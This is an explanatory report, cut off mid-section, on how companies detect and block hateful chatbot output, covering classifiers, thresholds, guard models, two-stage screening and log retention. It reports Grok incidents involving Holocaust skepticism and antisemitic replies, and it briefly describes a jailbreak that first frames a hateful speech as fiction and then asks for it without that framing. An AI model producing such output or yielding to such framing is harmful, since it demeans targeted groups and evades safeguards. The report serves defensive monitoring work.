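# Human oversight and monitoring of AI text systems to prevent hateful output

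## How AI text systems come to produce hateful language, and what monitoring covers

An AI text system is software that writes text in response to text. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but companies also build the same technology into search engines, tutoring apps and customer-service chats. Each system runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Most of what these systems write is harmless, but occasionally one writes something hateful. Because the software generates each answer on the spot, nobody at the company reads it before the user does. Monitoring means detecting hateful output and correcting the problem.

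The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users in a product. The deployer may be the developer itself or a business that rents the model from a developer. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, filters and interface. Its output is the text it generates, not the text its users write. Much of the research on online hate concerns users' posts on social media, and only some of it applies to output.

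### What counts as hate speech

International human rights law contains no universal definition of hate speech, as the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* acknowledges. The UN's working definition covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. The definition protects people, not institutions or ideas, so it covers output that demeans a religion's believers but not output that mocks its doctrine.

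European criminal law is much narrower. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish intentional, public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It also covers publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide in a manner likely to incite violence or hatred. The list of groups omits sexuality, gender, disability and age, though member states may add to it. The requirement of intent is also hard to apply to text that no person wrote.

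Some forms of hateful output are much easier to spot than others. Open abuse (slurs, insults, threats) is the easiest. Denial or justification of atrocities can be harder to recognize because it can come in a calm, even scholarly tone. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts how in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, described itself as "skeptical" of the figure of six million murdered Jews.

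AI text can stereotype people without being hostile. The Israeli academics Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman found old antisemitic tropes in current AI systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that popular chatbots were more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege, dominance and hierarchy, and less likely to associate them with warmth.

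An AI system can treat people unequally without using offensive words. Suppose a letting agent's chatbot replies warmly to an applicant with an English surname and curtly to one with a Nigerian surname, although both have the same income and references. Both replies are polite, so the bias is visible only when they are compared. Chatbots can also perform differently across languages. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, found that all the widely used chatbots it tested were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*.

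### A slur in a history lesson

Suppose a pupil asks a tutoring chatbot how newspapers of the 1930s wrote about Jewish refugees. The chatbot quotes a headline that contains a slur, then explains what the word did to the people it named. The same word aimed at a classmate would be abuse. Software that looks only for forbidden words cannot tell the two uses apart, and more sophisticated software can also fail. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reports research on users' posts, describes commercial moderation models that wrongly flag counter-speech, text that repeats hateful language to oppose it.

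Written policies allow a lesson that explains propaganda. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the categories that OpenAI used at the time, under which quoting a hateful statement to comment on it was not a violation. Microsoft's *default safety policies*, which apply to the OpenAI models that Microsoft rents to other businesses, grade text as safe, low, medium or high. A slur in a direct quotation rates low on the hate scale, and the default setting allows it. European criminal law would not prohibit the lesson either, because explaining propaganda is not incitement.

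If the lesson goes on to cover the Holocaust, Microsoft's separate scale for violence also matters. On that scale, Microsoft rates a historical reference to genocide as medium even "without endorsement or glorification". The default filter starts blocking at medium, so the policy, read literally, blocks a lawful and useful answer. Microsoft's policy and the EU decision also differ on age. Microsoft's own example of medium-level hate is a remark that old people should not be hired and belong in nursing homes. The filter blocks that remark by default, but the EU decision does not cover it because age is not one of its protected traits.

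A lawyer might reply that neither standard is really mistaken, because a criminal statute determines whom to punish and a company policy determines what a product should deliver. But companies also disagree. OpenAI's categories treated derogatory stereotypes as undesired content, whereas Microsoft rates stereotypes as low severity and delivers them unless the deployer tightens the setting. Any count of "hateful outputs" therefore depends on whose rules the counter applied.

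### Four routes to a hateful answer

Developers train models on web text that includes hate speech and stereotypes, and some hateful output comes from patterns the models learn from it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how harmful text can then follow from a neutral prompt, such as "The men started to", which a model might finish with the men killing each other. In the test reported in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), most prompts never produced toxic text, a wider category than hate speech. One sentence fragment about Trump supporters, run 100 times on each of two models, produced toxic text 27 times with LLaMA and three times with OLMo.

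Hateful output can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user writes to it. Small changes to these instructions can have large effects. In May 2025, Grok responded to a question about a baseball player's pay with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa; xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, as Czopek reports.

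Users can also steer the model toward hateful text. Some ask for it outright. Others ask indirectly, for instance by requesting a speech for a fascist character in a novel and then asking for the speech without the fictional framing. Prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, called jailbreaks, are common, and Microsoft screens for them separately.

Finally, the system may take in hateful text while answering, from a web page, an uploaded document or the conversation. When Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI traced part of the fault to an instruction to match the tone of the post being answered, which led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account.

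That case involved a faulty instruction, provocative users and hateful source text, so the routes can overlap. Distinguishing them matters for monitoring because the remedies differ. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but that does not remove a stereotype from a trained model. An investigator who has only the offending answer, without the instructions and surrounding text, may be unable to tell which remedy applies.

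### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers try to prevent hateful output during training, and they test models with difficult prompts before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any kind of measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is in at least partial working use.

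They say earlier tests fall short mainly because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use and because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. The OLMo result above illustrates the second problem. If a prompt yields toxic text three times in 100, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but somebody will see the toxic text once the product has millions of users.

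Deployed systems also change after release, as the Grok incidents illustrate, so a clean test result can quickly go out of date. Monitoring findings should inform the system's design and the next round of tests. But monitoring methods are still immature. At workshops NIST held in 2025, practitioners complained of a lack of standards, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

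### The path of one answer

A small education company might run the pupil's tutoring chatbot on a model rented from Microsoft. When the pupil types the question, the company's software adds its system prompt and perhaps a page from a textbook, then sends everything to the model. Microsoft's filter checks this incoming text, the model writes an answer, and the filter checks that too. People have already made the important choices by then. Microsoft's staff set the filter's default levels, and the education company decided whether to keep them.

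If the filter blocks the answer, it returns an error that names the category, and the education company's software determines what the pupil sees instead. Otherwise the answer goes to the pupil's screen. The deployer, the model's provider or both may keep a record of the exchange, depending on their contract and privacy rules.

Only a few answers reach human review, in which a person reads the answer and decides whether it breaks the rules. An answer may be reviewed because the pupil or a teacher complained, because software flagged it, or because it was picked in a random sample. The reviewer may work for the deployer, the developer or a contractor.

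Whoever controls the part that failed has to correct it. The education company can reword its system prompt, remove a bad source or change a filter setting. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the filter's owner must retrain the filter. Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI retrained its filter in 2023. The company drew samples from live traffic, masked personal information, had people label the texts and auditors recheck some of the labels, and trained the next version of the filter on the result.

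### Private chats and public posts

A hateful answer in a private chat usually has only one reader, but this also makes it harder to discover. A user who coaxed the answer out of the system is unlikely to complain, and there is usually no one else to report it. The company has to rely on its own screening and sampling, and practitioners told Rao and colleagues that reading people's conversations raises privacy problems.

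A bot that posts in public is in a different position because a single answer can reach a million readers before any employee sees it. On the social network X, for example, a user can tag Grok beneath someone else's post, and its reply appears as a post of its own. Outsiders often flag a hateful reply quickly, but by then the harm has begun, and screenshots remain after the reply is deleted. The reply also becomes part of a thread that the bot may read when it answers the next person.

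Companies can treat public and private settings separately. In July 2025, xAI froze Grok's account on X, but users could still talk to the bot on its private tab, according to the news outlet KEYT. The distinction can also matter legally, because the EU offences described above cover only public conduct.

### Counting what the software catches and misses

The software that screens text is a classifier, which labels a text or scores how likely it is to break a given rule. OpenAI's moderation tool gives a score between 0 and 1 for each category. According to a forum reply to Jimstacy2 (2024) in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, these scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the text is hateful. The threshold is the score at which the system acts, for example by blocking the text or sending it to a person.

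Lowering the threshold catches more hateful text but also flags more acceptable text. The invented figures below show this trade-off for 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are hateful (a prevalence of 0.1%).

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful and flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Hateful but missed (false negatives) | 10 | 40 |
| Acceptable but flagged (false positives) | 999 | 90 |
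| Acceptable and passed | 98,901 | 99,810 |
| Precision: share of flagged texts that are hateful | 90 of 1,089 (8%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Recall: share of hateful texts that are flagged | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

At the lower threshold, more than nine in ten of the classifier's flags are mistaken, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable texts. Acceptable texts are so numerous that even this small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

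Real prevalence may be lower still. In 2023, Markov and colleagues found hateful content involving threats in 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled. Because that figure covers one severe category and users' text, it is only a rough indication of how common hateful output is. If prevalence in output were that low, the classifier at its lower threshold would flag about 15 hateful texts in every 100,000, along with about 1,000 acceptable ones, so a reviewer would read about 65 acceptable texts for each hateful one.

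## Automatic screening of answers before they are shown

To screen answers automatically, a company has to turn a written rule into a score and the score into an action. People make choices at every step, and many of the false flags described above come from those choices rather than from the software.

### From a written rule to a blocked answer

OpenAI's current guide to its moderation models defines hate as content that promotes, incites or expresses hatred of people for their religion, race, caste, nationality, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The guide gives abuse of chess players as an example of harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group. Age is not on the list either, so OpenAI's definition would not cover the remark about old people and nursing homes that Microsoft's filter blocks.

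People then label example texts according to the rule, and a classifier learns from their labels. Markov and colleagues, who built an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier, found that vague instructions made labellers rely on their own judgement, which led to inconsistent labels and hindered the model's training. The team held regular sessions to discuss texts on which labellers and in-house auditors disagreed. It also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the texts whose labels contradicted the model's score. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all such texts.

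Hateful text is so rare in live traffic that random sampling finds very little of it. Markov and colleagues therefore also selected texts that the current classifier scored highly or near 0.5, where it was least certain. This yielded up to 22 times as many undesired texts for training. Microsoft does not use customers' prompts and answers to improve its filter without their consent, which is better for privacy but presumably leaves less live text for training.

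A classifier trained on unbalanced examples can mistake the mention of a group for hate. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another version flagged "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training texts containing that phrase were hateful. The team responded by adding about 69,000 artificial examples that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects, such as a black blanket. The classifier's score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on AUPRC, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

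Once trained, the classifier scores each new answer, and the deployer's software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is too high, the software can block the answer outright, ask the model to rewrite it, or deliver it and log it for later inspection. OpenAI's guide advises deployers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The moderation service sometimes returns an error instead of a score, so the deployer needs to decide in advance whether to deliver unscreened answers.

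Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, but OpenAI's scores arrive only when the whole answer is finished. A deployer who wants to block hateful text must hold the answer back until then or accept that the user may have already read most of it. *Guard models*, language models that developers have adapted to judge other models' text, can work faster. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) mentions one with a streaming variant that checks an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Because this variant judges incomplete text, it can mistake a quoted slur for abuse before the next sentence explains it.

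A threshold also needs maintenance because the model that produces the scores may change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns deployers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on particular scores.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and models that read the policy

The oldest method is a list of forbidden words. It is fast and cheap to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a text. But it blocks history lessons as well as abuse, and it misses polite Holocaust denial and simple disguises such as "k1ll" and "D3ath", which appear among OpenAI's training examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends fixed rules for clear-cut cases such as keyword matches and notes that they handle satire and coded language poorly.

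A trained classifier can take account of the surrounding words. But OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it infers the rule from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common and is not given the policy itself. If the company changes its policy, people have to label new examples and engineers must retrain the classifier.

Gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download, instead takes a written policy along with the text and returns a verdict with written reasoning. The deployer changes the rule by editing the policy. The education company from the earlier example could state that a slur quoted in a lesson is acceptable and include a sample lesson as an illustration.

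OpenAI's guide to writing such policies recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, in about 400 to 600 tokens. It discourages words like "generally" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Deployers can supply several policies at once, but each added policy slightly lowers accuracy.

The test scores are respectable rather than impressive. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the hardest test supplied several policies together and counted a text as correct only if the model got every label right. The larger version managed 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool of the same kind, scored 52.2%. These figures look worse than they are. A model that judged each of five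 policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. (Five is an assumed number; the evaluation does not give the real one.)

Two public tests used F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Both versions scored 82.9% on the examples that OpenAI published with its 2022 classifier. On ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly behind gpt-5-thinking and Safety Reasoner. None of these tests isolates hate speech in AI output.

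OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and computing power to run easily on everything. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select texts for closer checking. In some cases it also runs the slower check in parallel so that the user does not have to wait, and intervenes if the check finds a problem.

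OpenAI acknowledges that the model's written reasoning can include invented content, even policy language that is not in the policy supplied. An auditor cannot assume that a tidy explanation describes how the model reached its verdict.

Reasoning may not improve the verdicts. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a reasoning guard model and a label-only classifier on the same data and found no gain in accuracy from reasoning. The resulting small classifier averaged an F1 of 82.9% on public tests with about a hundredth of the computing. Na suggests that existing tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, so it might still be worth the extra computing for a difficult quotation or a coded insult.

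### Does supplying the definition help?

A model that reads the policy is appealing only if the policy improves its decisions. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested this with *structured decision models*, which take a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and return a score for each answer without explanation. They tested six of these models on four English datasets and compared them with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. People wrote the texts, so the results apply to AI output only by analogy.

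The researchers tested the six models and CoPE, a moderation model trained to apply supplied policies, with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Adding the definition clearly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in eight of 28 comparisons and clearly worsened it in eight. The other twelve were inconclusive. CoPE's agreement fell with the definition on three of the four datasets. Still, the definitions changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts on individual texts.

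One possible explanation is that human labels do not always follow the given definition, so a model that applied it more faithfully could score lower. Paschalides and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, editing the policy will change what the filter blocks, and deployers can only tell whether the change is an improvement by testing it on their own labelled answers.

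Breaking the decision into smaller questions, such as whether a text targeted people for a protected trait and whether it was abusive, did not reliably help either. Across three datasets, it clearly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Separate questions do leave a record of which criterion determined the decision, which might help a person reviewing a borderline case.

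The results on cost are more encouraging. On HateCheck, a set of short texts that researchers wrote to test hate detectors, the structured model Jev had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts) of 0.960, and GPT-6 Sol had 0.976. Jev cost $0.033 per thousand texts and took about a third of a second per text, while GPT-6 Sol cost $1.177 and took 1.4 seconds. But on real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, both models scored only about 0.69.

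Conventional trained classifiers performed much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. One scored 0.80 to 0.82 on whichever dataset it had learned from, but the classifiers lost up to 54 points on others. OpenAI's team had the same problem while building its 2022 classifier, when models trained on public datasets performed poorly on its live traffic. The advantage that OpenAI acknowledges in trained classifiers is therefore probably limited to companies that can label plenty of their own output. A small deployer without such labels might do better with a model that works from instructions.

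### Moderation models in use in late 2026

OpenAI's guide shows its free moderation model, omni-moderation-latest, screening answers from GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. The moderation model is much older. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and launched it in September 2024, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hate that includes threats. Those evaluations date from the launch and do not cover newer datasets or models.

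Microsoft supplies its filter with the models it hosts, but deployers who prefer to run their own can choose from many guard models. *UniGuard* (October 2026) cites Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard as widely used examples. *TRACE* (August 2026) also lists Google's ShieldGemma, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard. Of the guard models it evaluated, only three produce explanations of their verdicts, including gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard.

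Newer designs combine features of trained classifiers and models that read a policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that takes a question in ordinary language and a text, and returns a single continuous score. A deployer can therefore rewrite the rule and still adjust a threshold. The model reached an F1 of 91.3% in a test with finely divided categories. Buyers have to check what a product screens, because some guard models, such as HaloGuard 1.0, check only what users type and not the output.

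Google's Perspective API scores comments for toxicity, and researchers have often used it on AI output. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Google offers no direct help with migration. Anyone who relies on it will need a replacement and new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one tool does not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

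### Whether newer models write text that is harder to judge

Many hate detectors were trained on social media posts. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such detectors work on text from language models. The researchers asked six models to say good, neutral or harmful things about 34 groups of people, with and without jailbreak prompts, and collected 11,016 responses. Two of them labelled each response using the UN definition of hate speech, and a third joined when they disagreed. After refusals were removed, 7,838 texts remained, of which 3,641 were hateful.

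They ran eight detectors on these texts. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the best four, including LFTW, which is a Meta model, and TweetHate, which was trained on tweets.

| Detector | All six text generators | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI moderation (older version) | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 |

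The detectors performed better on AI text than on human comments, where OpenAI's detector scored only 0.632. But these figures are not grounds for optimism about live traffic, because nearly half of the HateBench texts are hateful, whereas the share in real output is tiny. OpenAI's detector had a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.896, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless texts. It would make far fewer errors on ordinary answers about recipes or spreadsheets, but a 19% error rate on live traffic would make it useless for blocking.

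All eight detectors did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's less natural and more varied wording, and partly to its swearing. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's, often as enthusiastic praise. Perspective classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, so much of the drop in performance came from false alarms. The drop varied by detector, and TweetHate's score barely changed.

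Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three additional models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. Two of those, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful text, nor did the current version of GPT-4. Mistral-Instruct, a small downloadable model, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. The OpenAI models' results are encouraging, but the tests used simple requests and two old jailbreaks, and other methods might succeed.

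They also leave a gap in the evidence, because a set of texts with no hate in it can be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how much hate it misses. Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still perform worse on newer OpenAI models than on GPT-3.5. That may be true of false alarms. Neither study included a leading model of late 2026, and it is still an open question whether today's detectors would recognise the rare hateful answer from one.

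### A fast check followed by a slow one

The case for combining two checks is mostly arithmetic, as in the following example, where all the numbers are assumed. A chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, of which 100 are hateful. A fast classifier checks every answer, catching 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. A slower classifier then checks only the flagged answers, catching 95% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. The two classifiers' errors are independent.

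| | Hateful | Harmless | Share that is hateful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All answers | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the fast classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | about 86 | about 200 | about 30% |

The fast classifier wrongly flags only one harmless answer in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its flags are mistaken. The second check removes about 98% of those mistaken flags and wrongly clears only four or five hateful answers. About 14 of the 100 hateful answers still reach users, ten of them because the fast classifier missed them. The second check can't catch answers it never receives, so OpenAI chooses high recall for its first classifier and tolerates the false alarms.

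The slow check covers only about one answer in a thousand, so the company can afford an expensive model for it. At the prices Paschalides and colleagues recorded, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $11,800 a day to read all 10 million answers. Jev would cost about $330, and sending only the roughly 10,000 answers it flags to GPT-6 Sol would add about $12. Real chatbot answers are longer than the test texts, so the bills would be higher, but using GPT-6 Sol for every answer would probably still cost many times more than using the two models together.

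OpenAI describes this arrangement for biology and self-harm but doesn't give comparable results for hate speech. Paschalides and colleagues tried a variation on hate speech in which Laya, a very fast model, classified every text, and the 20% with the least certain verdicts went to GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1 rose on all three datasets, from 0.658 to 0.729 in the best case. Unlike rechecking only flagged texts, this method can catch a hateful text that scored just below the threshold. The choice of second model still mattered, since sending the same share to GPT-5.6 Luna made the results worse on one dataset.

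### When both checks make the same mistake

The jump from 0.9% to 30% depends on the two checks making errors independently. In the example, the second check wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers it receives, the same rate as for any other harmless answers. But a classifier has already wrongly flagged those 10,000 answers, perhaps because they quote a slur or discuss a massacre, and they are likely to be difficult for other software too.

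If the second check wrongly flags 20% of the harmless answers flagged by the first, instead of 2%, about 2,000 of them remain alongside the 86 hateful ones, and precision falls to about 4%. If the second check repeated every verdict of the first, precision would stay at 0.9%, though the company would still have to pay for both checks.

Some evidence suggests that detectors share weaknesses. Shen and colleagues replaced words one at a time to see which most affected the results of Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's moderation tool. "Gay" had the largest effect on all three, and "lesbian", "whites" and "weak" were also among the most influential words for each. The three tools come from different makers, so buying a second detector from another company does not guarantee that it will have different weaknesses from the first.

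Testing a detector against labels from another of the same company's models may overstate its accuracy. Becker and colleagues had too many texts to label by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label them. Against those labels, OpenAI's moderation model scored an F1 of 0.891, well ahead of the next detector at 0.835. On the original HateBench texts, which people had labelled, it scored 0.838, slightly behind TweetHate. Becker and colleagues think its lead was probably due to both models coming from OpenAI. The texts also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a company that checks one OpenAI model with another could mistake agreement between related models for accuracy.

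The second check's false positive rate will appear too low if it is measured on ordinary answers. The practical remedy is to test the check on answers that the first has already flagged, with people supplying the correct labels.

### What wrong blocks cost users

If the company in the example blocked everything its fast classifier flagged, about 111 users would lose a legitimate answer for every hateful answer it stopped. With both checks, the figure would be between two and three if their errors were independent.

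If a filter wrongly blocks one answer in a thousand, someone who receives 20 answers a day would run into a wrong block about every 50 days, on average. But the errors are not spread evenly. A user who asks about recipes may never see one, while a pupil studying the 1930s could see several in an afternoon. Error rates can also differ between the groups being discussed. With the thresholds that Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that said gay people are awesome and that its narrator was glad to be gay. The researchers blame their thresholds, which they had set to get the best overall F1 score, so a setting that looks best on average can still work very badly for one subject.

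Overblocking can also remove answers that oppose hate. OpenAI warns that a refusal or other careful response may trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If a chatbot declines to repeat a racist claim and explains why it is false, a filter might block the explanation. The user then sees an error message and may conclude that the subject is forbidden.

A high threshold is not obviously the best choice, because the hateful answers it lets through can harm the people they target. A company running a chatbot for children may reasonably accept more wrongly blocked answers than one serving historians. A deployer can reduce the trade-off by blocking only the highest-scoring answers, asking the model to rewrite those in the middle range, and logging the rest. However, a rewritten history lesson might leave out the headline the pupil asked about, and the pupil would have no way of knowing.

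## Keeping records and sampling answers after they are sent

The chatbot in the earlier example gives 10 million answers a day, and about 14 of the 100 hateful ones get past both checks. To find those hateful answers afterwards, the company needs records of what the chatbot wrote and a way to search them. Much of the monitoring that companies describe is meant to catch customers who misuse a model, so it can overlook a hateful answer that nobody asked for.

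### Abuse monitoring on Azure

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, where businesses can rent OpenAI's models. Microsoft uses a filter to check each exchange as it happens. It also monitors for abuse by looking for patterns across many exchanges, to find customers (here, deployers) whose use of the service breaks its code of conduct.

Microsoft describes the process in four parts. Classifiers label harmful text in prompts and answers and grade its severity. Other software then looks for patterns and scores them, with higher scores for frequent or severe harmful content and for signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. The third part is review, usually by a language model, which may check a sample of the flagged exchanges. If the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the text and confirm or correct the verdict. Once the review has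 confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers can lose access to the service for severe or repeated abuse.

If pupils spend a week trying to make the tutoring chatbot insult immigrants, Microsoft's software might well detect this, and the education company might get an email. If the chatbot instead makes a single antisemitic remark to a pupil who asked an innocent question, the classifiers may flag it, but it is unlikely to score highly without a pattern or sign of intent. If the classifiers miss the remark, probably nobody at Microsoft will ever read it.

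Microsoft stores text for human review in the same region as the customer's system and keeps each customer's text separate. It does not store the exchanges that a language model reviews. According to Microsoft, only authorised employees can read the stored text, and only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve exchanges by request number, from specially secured computers, after a team manager has approved temporary access. For systems deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there. OpenAI cannot see the text, so it can't learn from these records how its models fail on Azure.

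Microsoft used to state in its documentation that it kept this text for up to 30 days. A customer, Simon, noticed that the figure had disappeared, and a Microsoft employee confirmed in February 2025 that it still applied. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff gave the same figure in January 2026, when Lesson (2026) asked in *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* how to avoid storage altogether. Both confirmations are forum replies, which are weaker evidence than a contract.

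### Customers who opt out

Customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring if they handle confidential material that they do not want Microsoft to store, or have no right to let it store. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. A small education company would probably not qualify.

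Once Microsoft approves a customer, it stops storing the customer's text for abuse monitoring and stops having people review it. The customer can verify this in its Azure settings, where the "ContentLogging" property has the value "false". Software may still check prompts and answers as they pass through. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

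The customer also takes on more of the work. Eight (2025) asked in *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form* what safeguards an applicant needs, and a Microsoft moderator listed content filters, access controls, staff training, an incident plan and detailed logs of prompts and answers. (The moderator also wrote that automated monitoring stops, which contradicts Microsoft's official documentation.) But the moderator who answered Lesson recommended keeping prompts and answers out of the customer's own logs. Both recommendations are sensible for their purposes, but a company that followed the second would have no answers to sample.

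### How long other companies keep chats, and who reads them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) have different rules for consumers and businesses. The main documents for consumers are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Businesses usually connect their own software to a model through an API (a programming interface), and the rules for them are in OpenAI's data guide, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Additional usage policies*.

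| Service | Usual retention | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | For security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; their classification scores, up to 7 years |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default; temporary chats, 72 hours | Chats that a person has reviewed, up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
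| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | For legal reasons or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | For legal reasons or to enforce its usage policy |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Not stated |

These retention periods limit how far back an investigation can go. If a parent complains six weeks after a pupil received a hateful answer, OpenAI and Anthropic will have deleted their ordinary API records, but Google should still have its copy.

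Google Cloud has different rules from the Gemini API. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. It exempts customers that have negotiated a master agreement. The policy mentions prompts but not answers, and prompts alone are little help in finding hateful output. For some powerful models from other developers, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days.

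The companies also differ on who may read the text. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open consumers' chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users can opt out of having their chats read to improve the models, and OpenAI logs every access. Google's reviewers, who include contractors, read some Gemini chats and judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors. Users can stop reviews meant to improve Google's products, but not those meant to protect Google, its users and the public.

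Anthropic has tighter rules for businesses using its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access if, for example, software has flagged the text, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

A deployer should not rely on these records for its own investigations. OpenAI, for instance, keeps nothing from calls to its moderation service, so a deployer that wants to know later why a text passed has to save the score itself, along with the threshold and the versions of the model and system prompt in use at the time. Some suppliers make this easier. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the deployer and run from the user's request to the model's answer. These logs are on by default for many API calls in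 projects created since October 26, 2026.

### The privacy objection

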